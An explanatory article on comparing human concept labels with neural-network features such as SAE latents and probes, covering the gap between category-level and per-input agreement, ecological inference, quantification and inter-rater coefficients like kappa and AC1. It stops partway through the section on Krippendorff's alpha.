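# Agreement between human concept labels and model features, by category and by single input

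## Concept labels, model features and two levels of agreement

Interpretability research studies the inside of neural networks to explain what they do. Much of it consists of claims that tie part of a model to a human concept, for example that a certain neuron represents dogs or a certain direction represents anger. The usual evidence is that the part matches human judgement, and researchers measure that match at two levels. At the category level, they compare totals, names or groupings that belong to a whole class of inputs. At the single-input level, they compare the human judgement with the model's response for each text or image and count how often the two agree. The same part of a model can match well at one level and poorly at the other.

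### What people label

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct unit of information that remains identifiable across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". They allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word, but a comparison with people can cover only concepts that people can name. A concept label is a person's judgement of whether a named property is present in an input.

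A concept label such as "anger" can combine several annotators' ratings of a short text. For *BRIGHTER* (2025), Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues collected emotion labels for nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Annotators judged perceived emotion, meaning what most people would think the writer felt. They selected every emotion that they thought applied and rated its intensity from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The team counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators had rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeded 0.5. Other projects use a simple majority. The labels in *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) needed two votes out of three, or three out of five.

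These rules can give different labels to the same ratings. Suppose five annotators rate a message 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for anger. The average is 0.6, so the message is angry under the *BRIGHTER* rule, but a majority vote would label it not angry because only two of the five annotators saw any anger. The human labels therefore depend on a cut-off that somebody chose before the labels were compared with model features.

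### What a model computes

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers, one per layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case, a neuron whose activation is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When a researcher changes the activation by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that seem to people to have no connection with each other, which is called polysemanticity.

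Researchers therefore turned to other units. Writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A network could then represent more concepts than it has neurons if the directions are almost perpendicular to one another.

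The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network, finds such directions by rewriting a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from *z*. Each position in *z* is called a latent. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each layer of Llama 3.1, an open language model. SAE training uses no labels for concepts such as anger or coffee. Afterwards, a person, or more often another language model, reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description of it.

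A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on concept labels to predict the label from the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a prediction. Probes are trained to agree with people on single inputs, whereas SAE latents are trained without concept labels, so researchers have to check whether they agree. Barez and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. Later layers of the model may never use it.

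The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: single neurons, directions, the elements of an SAE's dictionary and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Barez and colleagues also require that a feature influence what the model does with the concept. A broad definition is enough for studying agreement with people, so a feature here is any internal quantity of a model that someone interprets as representing something, such as a neuron, an SAE latent or a probe's output.

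### From a number to a yes or no

An activation is a number and a concept label is a yes or a no, so comparing them usually requires a threshold. A feature "fires" on an input when its activation exceeds that threshold. The SAE's design may partly determine when a feature fires. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, and the latent outputs zero below it. A Top-*k* SAE keeps only the *k* largest values on each input, so whether one latent fires depends on how strongly the others respond.

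The analyst then adds their own cut-off, and a firing rate is hard to interpret without it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE latents with human yes/no labels image by image and counted a latent as on whenever its activation was above 0. They deliberately ignored the magnitude because they consider a latent badly separated if its strength encodes several concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, also uses 0. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a stricter threshold when it reports how often features are active, counting only activations above the median of all positive activations in the SAE.

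Language models read text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feature has an activation on every token. Ronge and colleagues treated a whole sentence as one input. To get one number for it, they took the largest activation in the sentence and, as a second measure, the average of the activations above zero.

### Ten messages

Suppose people label five of ten messages angry, and someone has found a feature that seems to stand for anger. The threshold is 0.

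| Message | People | Activation | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take me off this list, I am furious | angry | 4.1 | yes |
| 2. I'm so angry I could scream | angry | 3.2 | yes |
| 3. You lied to me again | angry | 0.9 | yes |
| 4. Third late parcel this month. Superb work. | angry | 0 | no |
| 5. Don't bother calling back | angry | 0 | no |
| 6. *Fast & Furious* is on at nine | not angry | 2.0 | yes |
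| 7. Is Angry Birds still free? | not angry | 0.6 | yes |
| 8. See you at six | not angry | 0 | no |
| 9. Thanks, that fixed it | not angry | 0 | no |
| 10. Which platform for Leeds? | not angry | 0 | no |

People find anger in 50% of the messages and the feature fires on 50%, so the two rates match exactly. But a two-by-two table shows that the feature fires on only three of the messages in which people find anger.

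| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: angry** | 3 true positives | 2 false negatives | 5 |
| **People: not angry** | 2 false positives | 3 true negatives | 5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Per-input agreement is the share of inputs in the two cells where the human label and the feature agree, here (3 + 3) / 10, or 6 in 10. Three further measures from the same table use the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

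- Precision is the share of inputs on which the feature fires that carry the human label: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5.
- Recall is the share of inputs carrying the human label on which the feature fires: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5. Some papers call it sensitivity.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/10.

None of the three uses the true negatives, which is an advantage when the base rate, the share of all inputs on which the concept is present, is low. If one message in a hundred were angry, a feature that never fired would agree with people on 99 of every hundred messages but have a recall of zero. The 6 in 10 in the small example is also not much better than chance. Somebody who picked five of the ten messages at random would pick two and a half angry ones on average. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for this kind of chance agreement.

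The rates match because the two kinds of error are equally frequent. The feature's total is TP + FP and the human total is TP + FN, so the totals differ by FP − FN, and here the two false alarms cancel the two misses. Precision and recall are equal for the same reason. This effect is well known in quantification, the task of estimating how common a class is. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains that single classifications get worse as the sum of the two errors grows, while the estimated total gets worse as the difference between them grows.

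Changing the threshold can affect the two levels of agreement differently. In the example, the five positive activations have a median of 2.0. If the feature counts as firing only above that value, it fires only on messages 1 and 2. Its rate drops to 20%, against the human rate of 50%, so the rates no longer match. But per-input agreement rises from 6 to 7 in 10, as precision rises to 2 in 2 and recall falls to 2 in 5.

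### Four things called a category-level match

Comparing rates is one of several comparisons people use to say that a feature matches a concept without checking single inputs.

A feature can fire at the same rate as people apply a label in each category. For example, people might call 40% of complaints and 2% of invoices angry, and the feature might fire on the same percentages. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports firing rates by class for two SAE features as additional support for the view that SAE dimensions capture visual concepts. Such rates show that a feature separates some classes from others, but not which members of a class it fires on.

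A feature named from its strongest examples can have a sensible name and still fire on inputs that no reader would put under that name. For instance, if the twenty texts on which a feature is most active all mention coffee, somebody may name it "coffee". Ronge and colleagues found a latent in Llama 3.1 with the automatic description "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin"; it seems to respond to the letters "coff". Another latent, described as concerning exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires on the exposure setting of a camera. They chose these cases by hand, so the examples do not show how common the fault is.

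Some human labels are assigned to a class and copied to every member. If an annotator writes "red" beside the species northern cardinal, every photograph of a cardinal inherits the label, including those of the mostly brown females. The annotator has not judged any particular photograph, so the copied labels are not per-input evidence. They are easy to mistake for it because a researcher can still compare label and feature photograph by photograph and fill in a two-by-two table. If a feature for red correctly stays inactive on a photograph of a brown female, that comparison would count it as a miss.

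**Groupings that coincide with human categories.** Suppose a computer groups photographs by the similarity of the activations they produce in a model, and gets one group of birds and one of vehicles, much as people would. The grouping as a whole matches the human one. There may be no single feature that activates for the birds, and a few misplaced photographs barely affect the match.

### Which level a use requires

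For some purposes, a match over categories is enough. A firm may want to know what share of its mail is angry without needing to know which letters are. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect classifier that finds exactly the right number of positives, 1,000, because its errors cancel, though the paper also warns that simple counting is unreliable once test conditions change. A match over categories can also support a claim about what a model distinguishes in general. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four grades of closeness to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and found that the activation of a second coffee latent rose with each grade. This is reasonable evidence, though from a small set of sentences, that the model separates coffee from other topics and that this latent is involved.

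It is much weaker evidence about any one word. In a passage about a barista, the same latent fired on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". These misses don't matter if the question is whether the passage concerns coffee, since the latent fires elsewhere in it. But they would mislead someone who assumed that a word has nothing to do with coffee because the latent did not fire on it.

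The difference matters in practice when someone uses a feature to judge a single input, as a safety monitor would. A filter that blocks a request whenever a "harmful request" feature fires might block the same share of requests as human reviewers, but still block harmless ones and let harmful ones through. The operator can use the filter's precision to judge how far to trust an alarm, and its recall to judge how far to trust the absence of one. Calculating either requires human labels on the same requests.

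The examples used to name a feature cannot supply the second figure, because they are all inputs on which it fired. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated it by having a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples and counting how many made the feature fire. Most features did well. But of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A monitor that relied on one of those 82 features would miss at least half of the inputs that resemble the examples behind its name. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges rated 79% of a sample of 62 non-activating texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The study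 excluded features that were rare or that stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which may have favoured simpler ones.

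## What matching rates imply about single inputs

In the ten-message example, people and the feature each picked out half the messages but agreed on only six of the ten. Matching rates therefore do not determine how often the two agree on single inputs, although they do set limits that follow from the two-by-two table.

### The range of possible agreement

Let *p* be the share of a category that people label with the concept, *q* the share on which the feature fires, and *a* the share on which both happen (the true positives). The false negatives then make up *p* − *a* of the category, the false positives *q* − *a*, and the true negatives the remaining 1 − *p* − *q* + *a*. Adding the true positives to the true negatives gives the agreement:

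agreement = 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*a*

Once the two rates are known, only *a* can vary. It cannot exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*, because a true positive needs both the label and the firing. It also has a minimum. If people label 80% of the category and the feature fires on 80%, the two sets add up to 160% of the category, so they must overlap on at least 60% of it. In general the overlap is at least *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that number is negative. Putting the largest and smallest overlap into the formula gives

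|*p* + *q* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*p* − *q*|

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the accuracies of a person and an image classifier to derive the same limits on how often both can be right or both wrong about an image. Statisticians call the limits on the overlap Fréchet bounds, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the idea to the logician George Boole in 1854.

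If the rates match, the upper limit on agreement is 100% and the lower limit is |2*p* − 1|. At *p* = *q* = 0.5, as in the ten messages, the lower limit is zero, so any level of agreement is possible. At *p* = *q* = 0.02, the lower limit is 96%, but agreement that high is not strong evidence that the feature tracks anger. Among 1,000 messages, people might label 20 angry and the feature might fire on 20 others. The two would still agree on the 960 messages that neither picked out, with precision and recall both at zero. If the firing were unrelated to anger, the expected agreement would be 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%. Geirhos and colleagues warn of the same effect in accurate observers, who agree on many trials by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images.

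### Two categories with matching rates

Suppose a firm receives 100 complaints and 100 enquiries. People label 80 of the complaints and 20 of the enquiries as angry, and the feature also fires on 80 complaints and 20 enquiries. A bar chart of the rates by category would show a perfect match in all of the following cases.

| Overlap between label and firing | True positives, complaints | True positives, enquiries | Agreement, all messages | Recall, all messages |
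|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Independent within each category | 64 | 4 | 68% | 68% |
| Smallest possible | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

We would expect the middle row from a feature that responds to something typical of complaints other than anger, such as the word "refund". If "refund" occurred in 80% of complaints and 20% of enquiries, whatever their tone, the feature would fire on 64 of the 80 angry complaints and 4 of the 20 angry enquiries. Its 68% agreement is better than the 50% expected from picking 100 of the 200 messages at random. But it would be useless for telling an angry complaint from a calm one, since it would fire on 80% of both.

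The category rates are still useful. The overall rates alone, 50% for people and 50% for the feature, are consistent with any level of agreement from 0% to 100%. The category rates raise the lower limit to 60%.

### Covariance between and within categories

Covariance measures how far the label and the firing go together. For two yes/no variables it is *a* − *pq*, the actual overlap minus the overlap expected if they were independent. It splits exactly into two parts. Writing *p*ᶜ, *q*ᶜ and *a*ᶜ for the shares in one category, and weighting each category by its size,

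total covariance = average of (*p*ᶜ − *p*)(*q*ᶜ − *q*) + average of (*a*ᶜ − *p*ᶜ*q*ᶜ)

The between-category part is positive when the feature fires more in the categories where people apply the label more often. The within-category part is positive when the feature fires more on inputs with the label than on inputs without it in the same category.

In the example each category's rates lie 0.3 above or below the overall 0.5, so the between-category part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 however the single messages overlap. If label and firing are independent within each category, the within-category part is zero and the total is 0.09. Dividing by the variance, which is 0.25 for both variables, gives a correlation of 0.36 over the 200 single messages. The two pairs of category rates correlate at 1.0, and messages within either category correlate at 0. (Any two points lie on a line, but the correlation would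 also be 1.0 with twenty categories if the rates matched in all of them and were not all the same.)

The difference between complaints and enquiries also accounts for all of the agreement beyond chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses the identity that observed agreement minus chance agreement equals twice the covariance. In the example, 0.68 − 0.50 = 2 × 0.09. Cohen's kappa is 0.36 over all messages but 0 within each category.

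With the smallest possible overlap, the within-category part is −0.04 and the total is 0.05. The correlation is then 0.2 over all messages but −0.25 within each category. A researcher who pooled the messages would find a weak positive relation, even though the feature fires less often on angry messages than on calm ones among both complaints and enquiries.

### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

The sociologist W. S. Robinson made this argument about people and places in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Many studies of crime, voting and birth rates had tried to learn about individuals from what he called ecological correlations, which are correlations between the percentages of areas. He used the 1930 United States census to calculate the same correlations for individuals, the 48 states and nine large geographic divisions.

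| Characteristics correlated | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The area figures in the first row have the right sign but are about four to five times too large, and those in the second row have the wrong sign. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, yet divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy. That is possible only if illiteracy within at least one of the two groups was lower in those divisions.

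Robinson's explanation was that an area's percentages come from the margins of its two-by-two table, and the margins do not determine the cells. His formula for the link between the three correlations is the covariance split in another form. Rearranged, it reads

*r* = η₁η₂ *r*ₑ + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) *r*𝓌

where *r* is the correlation over individuals, *r*ₑ the correlation between group percentages and *r*𝓌 the average correlation within groups. Each η² is the share of one variable's variance that lies between groups. In the example of complaints and enquiries, both are 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so *r* = 0.36 × 1.0 + 0.64 × *r*𝓌. The category rates supply the first term but not *r*𝓌, which can be anything from −0.25 to 1.

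By the same formula, the group correlation exceeds the individual one whenever the correlation within groups is no stronger than the individual correlation, unless all three are equal. Robinson considered this the usual situation. He also showed why merging small areas into larger ones tends to increase the group correlation, as it did when he went from states to divisions. The choice of categories can therefore affect a comparison of features with human labels. A feature may correlate more strongly with human labels over ten broad topics than over a hundred narrow ones without agreeing with people on any more texts.

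### When category data do inform about single inputs

Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. Social scientists came to use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a group correlation as an individual one. Later writers studied what can still be learnt about individuals from group data, a problem now known as ecological inference.

In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that group percentages give a range for the individual quantity, and that range can be very wide. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents in the same age group, so these totals allow anywhere from none to all of the Black residents to have been illiterate. In the full table in Robinson's paper, 4,000 of them were illiterate, about 5%.

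Researchers can narrow such a range only by assuming something about the individuals. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) assumes only the direction of certain associations, not their size. If we assume that the feature fires at least as often on angry messages as on calm ones within each category, agreement in the example must lie between 68% and 100%, rather than between 60% and 100%. For *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018), Jiang, King and colleagues collected 459 datasets with known individual figures. In the real datasets that met their rules, their assumptions narrowed the range by about 45% on average, and the range still included the true value more than 97% of the time.

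Regression gives a single estimate, but it needs a stronger assumption. In any category, the feature's firing rate is

*q*ᶜ = *p*ᶜ × recall + (1 − *p*ᶜ) × false-positive rate

where the false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the human label on which the feature fires. If recall and the false-positive rate were the same everywhere, the categories would lie on a straight line. Extending the line to *p*ᶜ = 1 would give the recall, and extending it to *p*ᶜ = 0 would give the false-positive rate. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, set out when this works. Recall and the false-positive rate may vary between categories, but not in a way related to how common the concept is in a category or how large the category is. It is also enough if this holds among categories that are alike on other measured characteristics, provided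 the analysis controls for those characteristics.

The "refund" feature violates the assumption. Its two categories lie at 20% and 80% on both measures, so the line runs from 0 to 1 and the regression estimates a recall of 100% and no false positives. In fact, the feature's recall is 80% among complaints, where anger is common, and 20% among enquiries, where it is rare. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe a rival method, the neighbourhood model, which assumes that all members of an area behave alike. Here, that would mean the feature fires equally often on angry and calm messages in the same category, which gives an estimated agreement of 68%. Both methods fit the category rates perfectly, so the rates provide no reason to prefer either.

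The assumption failed in the 1968 presidential election. George Wallace, the segregationist candidate, won the most support in North Carolina counties with more Black residents, so a regression on the county figures would suggest that Black voters preferred him. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a survey in which only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters supported him more in counties with more Black residents. When Kuriwaki and McCartan tested current methods on data with known answers, all of them tended to overstate how differently racial groups vote. In an earlier paper, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), they recommend that analysts routinely check how much their estimates change if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

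Some epidemiologists think the warnings have gone too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* disputes the belief that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations between groups. This objection is fair for questions about causes, because individual data can also be confounded. But whether a feature fires on the inputs that people label is a question about single inputs, so the objection doesn't help answer it.

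If all members of a category share the label, the rates determine agreement without any assumption. Then *p* = 1 and both limits on agreement equal *q*, so a feature that fires on 93% of the category matches the human labels on exactly 93% of it. If no member has the label, agreement is exactly 1 − *q*. The first case requires every member to really have the property, which rules out labels copied from the category to its members, such as "red" for every northern cardinal.

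Category rates limit agreement more tightly when the category is nearly uniform. The gap between the highest and lowest possible agreement is twice the smallest of *p*, *q*, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. If people label 97% of a category and the feature fires on 90%, agreement lies between 87% and 93%, and recall between about 90% and 93%. But the feature may be right on all of the 3% that are exceptions, or on none of them. The category rates therefore don't show whether the feature can find exceptions, such as one threatening letter among routine mail.

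Researchers who study voting depend on methods for group data because ballots are secret. Interpretability researchers can normally read a sample of the inputs, label them and compare the labels with the feature, which gives a much more certain answer than any of those methods.

### From single inputs to totals

High agreement on single inputs does not guarantee a good estimate of how often a rare concept occurs. The rates given by label and feature can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so a detector that agrees with people on 95% of inputs gets the rate right to within five percentage points. That is accurate enough for a concept present in half of the inputs, but not for one present in 2%.

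If a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 runs on 10,000 messages, 200 of them angry, it fires on 180 of the angry messages and 490 of the others. It is right on about 95% of the messages, but counting its 670 alarms would put the share of angry messages at 6.7% instead of 2%.

Quantification researchers call this procedure "classify and count". *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows mathematically that it is rarely unbiased. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* derives how the error depends on the base rate. If *p* is now the true rate, missed angry messages lower the estimate by *p* × (1 − recall), and false positives raise it by (1 − *p*) × the false-positive rate. For this detector, the two errors cancel only if exactly one third of the messages are angry. The detector overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.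 A match with the human rate in some category may therefore mean only that about a third of that category's messages are angry.

The usual correction, "adjusted count", reverses the formula for the firing rate. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, give it as

estimated rate = (firing rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

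For the detector this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true value. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the correction back to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. The correction requires the recall and the false-positive rate to be the same in the new data as in the labelled data used to measure them. With rare concepts, a small change matters a lot. If the false-positive rate in the new messages were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the corrected estimate would be about 0.8%, and at 0.03 it would be negative.

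Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 quantification methods on 40 datasets, and no method was best in every case. Median Sweep, one of the two that did best with yes/no labels, computes the adjusted count at many thresholds and takes the median. Someone estimating a rate from a feature's activations could do the same if they had enough labelled inputs to measure recall and false positives at each threshold.

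### Noisy labels and a change over time

Bose and Thomas (2026) argue in *LearnOpt* that labels too noisy to trust one by one can still support a firm conclusion about totals. They used a language model to sort 1,496 questions from NEET, India's entrance examination for medical schools, into five types by the skill required. Questions that asked candidates to find a false statement or eliminate options made up about 20% to 29% of each year's questions between 2016 and 2021, and 31% to 35% in 2023 and 2024, after a cut to the syllabus. A second language model sorted 74 of the questions as a check and agreed with the first on 50 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, which is conventionally called moderate. Bose and Thomas still consider the shift well supported, because errors on single questions tend to average out over hundreds of them as long as the pattern of errors is the same in both periods.

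The argument is partly right. Suppose a model finds 80% of elimination questions and mislabels 10% of the others as elimination questions. If the true share rises from 20% to 30%, the measured share rises from 24% to 31%. Constant error rates distort both measured shares and shrink the difference between them, but do not create one. If instead the true share stays at 20% and the false-positive rate doubles to 20%, the measured share rises from 24% to 32%, although the examination has not changed. The conclusion depends on whether the error rates stayed constant, and a kappa from a single set of 74 questions cannot show that. With five types, the false-positive rate for one type also depends on the mix of the others, which may change too.

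The study contains two examples of changing errors. Because access to the main model was limited, the second model initially labelled 136 of the questions, most of them from 2023 and 2024. It labelled more questions as elimination than the main model did, and the two models' labels differed significantly (*p* = 0.0009). This would have exaggerated the shift, so Bose and Thomas had the main model relabel those questions. They also tried to add the 2025 examination, for which they had only short summaries of the questions. The measured change was the largest in the study, but two models agreed on only 30.6% of the labels. Bose and Thomas left that year out because they could not tell whether the change was real or an artefact.

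Using one model throughout removes differences between models, but that model may still make different errors on older and newer questions, which may differ in wording and format. The reported significance of the shift (*p* = 0.0005) doesn't address this, since it only accounts for chance in which questions were drawn. A direct test would need human labels from both periods. The only human labels so far come from a co-author preparing for the examination, who labelled ten questions under a simpler scheme with no elimination type. He or she called all ten "recall", including five that the model had classed as elimination. The shift may well be real, but the evidence for it depends on an unchecked assumption about how the model labels single questions.

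## Inter-rater reliability coefficients at different levels

The kappa of 0.51 between the two language models in the NEET study is one of several coefficients that psychologists and medical researchers use to measure agreement between raters. These coefficients also work for a feature if we treat it as another rater, counting firing as a yes and not firing as a no. They correct for chance agreement, but in their usual form they do not separate agreement within categories from differences between categories.

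### Kappa over all inputs and within categories

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters with rates *p* and *q* would agree on average if they rated independently, *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

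In the example of complaints and enquiries, the "refund" feature has a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36 over all 200 messages. Within either category alone, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

A coefficient computed on single messages can therefore reflect the categories alone, so it is not enough to show agreement within them. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* quotes the widely used Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.36 counts as "fair". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

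The remedy is a stratified kappa, which takes chance agreement from each category's own rates. One way to combine the categories, weighting each by its size, is

stratified κ = average of (observed − chance) / average of (1 − chance)

Suppose a better feature fires on 76 of the 80 angry complaints and on 4 calm ones, but its firing on enquiries is still unrelated to anger.

| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
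|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |
| Enquiries | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| All messages, pooled | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| All messages, stratified | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |

The stratified figure removes the contribution of the categories, but it is still an average, and here it describes neither category well. The separate kappas are worth reporting beside it if each category has enough inputs. When nearly every input in a category has the same label, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a couple of inputs can change kappa a lot. The formula above gives such a category little weight, whereas a plain average of the separate kappas would give it as much weight as any other.

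The pooled kappa is also useful. The "refund" feature helps someone find angry messages in mixed mail, even if it detects only complaints. However, this is not evidence that the feature tracks anger.

Kappa also depends on how finely people divide the labels. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example of 366 pairs of ratings on a scale of poor, fair, good and excellent, with a kappa of 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raises it to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raises it to 0.31. A feature may likewise appear to agree better with human labels for "anger" than with separate labels for fury and irritation. Weighted kappa keeps the grades separate and gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

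### Rare concepts

Many features stand for concepts that occur on very few tokens. If people label 20 of 1,000 tokens with a concept, and a feature fires on 10 of those and on 10 others, raw agreement is 98%. But chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49.

In 1990 the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of this kind. The first is that kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. If people and the feature had each picked 500 of the 1,000 tokens, the same 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96.

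The second paradox is that, for the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they apply a label. Suppose people label 60 of 100 messages angry and the other 40 calm. One feature fires on 45 angry messages and 25 calm ones, and another fires on 25 angry messages and 5 calm ones. Each feature agrees with people on 60 messages. The first feature fires on 70% of messages, which is closer to the human rate of 60% than the second feature's 30%, but its kappa is 0.13 and the second feature's is 0.26.

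For judging features, the second result seems reasonable. The first feature fires on 75% of angry messages and 62.5% of calm ones, so it barely distinguishes them. The second fires on 42% of angry messages and 12.5% of calm ones. It misses more angry messages, but its firing is better evidence of anger. A coefficient that gave a higher score for a closer match in rates would be more like a category-level measure.

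Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement separately for yes and no. Positive agreement is the F1 score under another name, and negative agreement puts the true negatives in place of the true positives. For the 1,000 tokens they are 0.50 and 0.99. The pair shows at once that the 98% comes from tokens without the concept. The drawback is that neither figure corrects for chance. When the two rates match at *p*, kappa and positive agreement are linked by

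κ = (positive agreement − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Positive agreement of 0.50 corresponds to a kappa of 0.49 when the base rate is 2%, but to a kappa of 0 when the base rate is 50%.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different remedy in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), which introduced AC1 as a more stable coefficient. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' rates of yes labels. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some inputs and guess yes or no with equal probability on the rest, and he treated an even split of yes and no labels as a sign of guessing. With yes/no labels the chance term cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, and it shrinks towards zero when the concept is rare. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013),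 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Gwet co-wrote that paper, and AC1 became much more popular afterwards.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. As a result, at a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as a concept gets rarer, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. The example of 1,000 tokens with 20 human labels shows the consequences for features.

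| Feature | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 10 labelled tokens and 10 others | 98% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Fires on 20 tokens at random (expected) | 96% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Fires on 20 tokens, none of them labelled | 96% | −0.02 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Never fires | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

AC1 gives nearly the same value to a feature that finds half of the labelled tokens and one that never fires, so it is a poor choice for sparse features. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own interpretive scale, but they reject applying the Landis and Koch scale to it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* counts AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage, but warns against comparing its values with kappa's.

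In 2011, the geographers Robert Pontius and Marco Millones argued for dropping kappa and splitting disagreement into two parts. Quantity disagreement is the difference between the two rates. Allocation disagreement is the rest, where a false positive in one place offsets a false negative in another. In the ten-message example, quantity disagreement is zero and allocation disagreement is 40%. The split suits features well because comparing rates can detect only quantity disagreement. It does not correct for chance, so for rare concepts it needs to be reported with positive agreement or kappa.

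### Several raters, missing labels and spans of text

Human labels often come from more than two people. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions of Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa is based on every pair of ratings on the same input. If two of five annotators call a message angry and the other three don't, four of the ten pairs agree. Averaging this share over all messages gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. Every message needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different messages.

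The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff started from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

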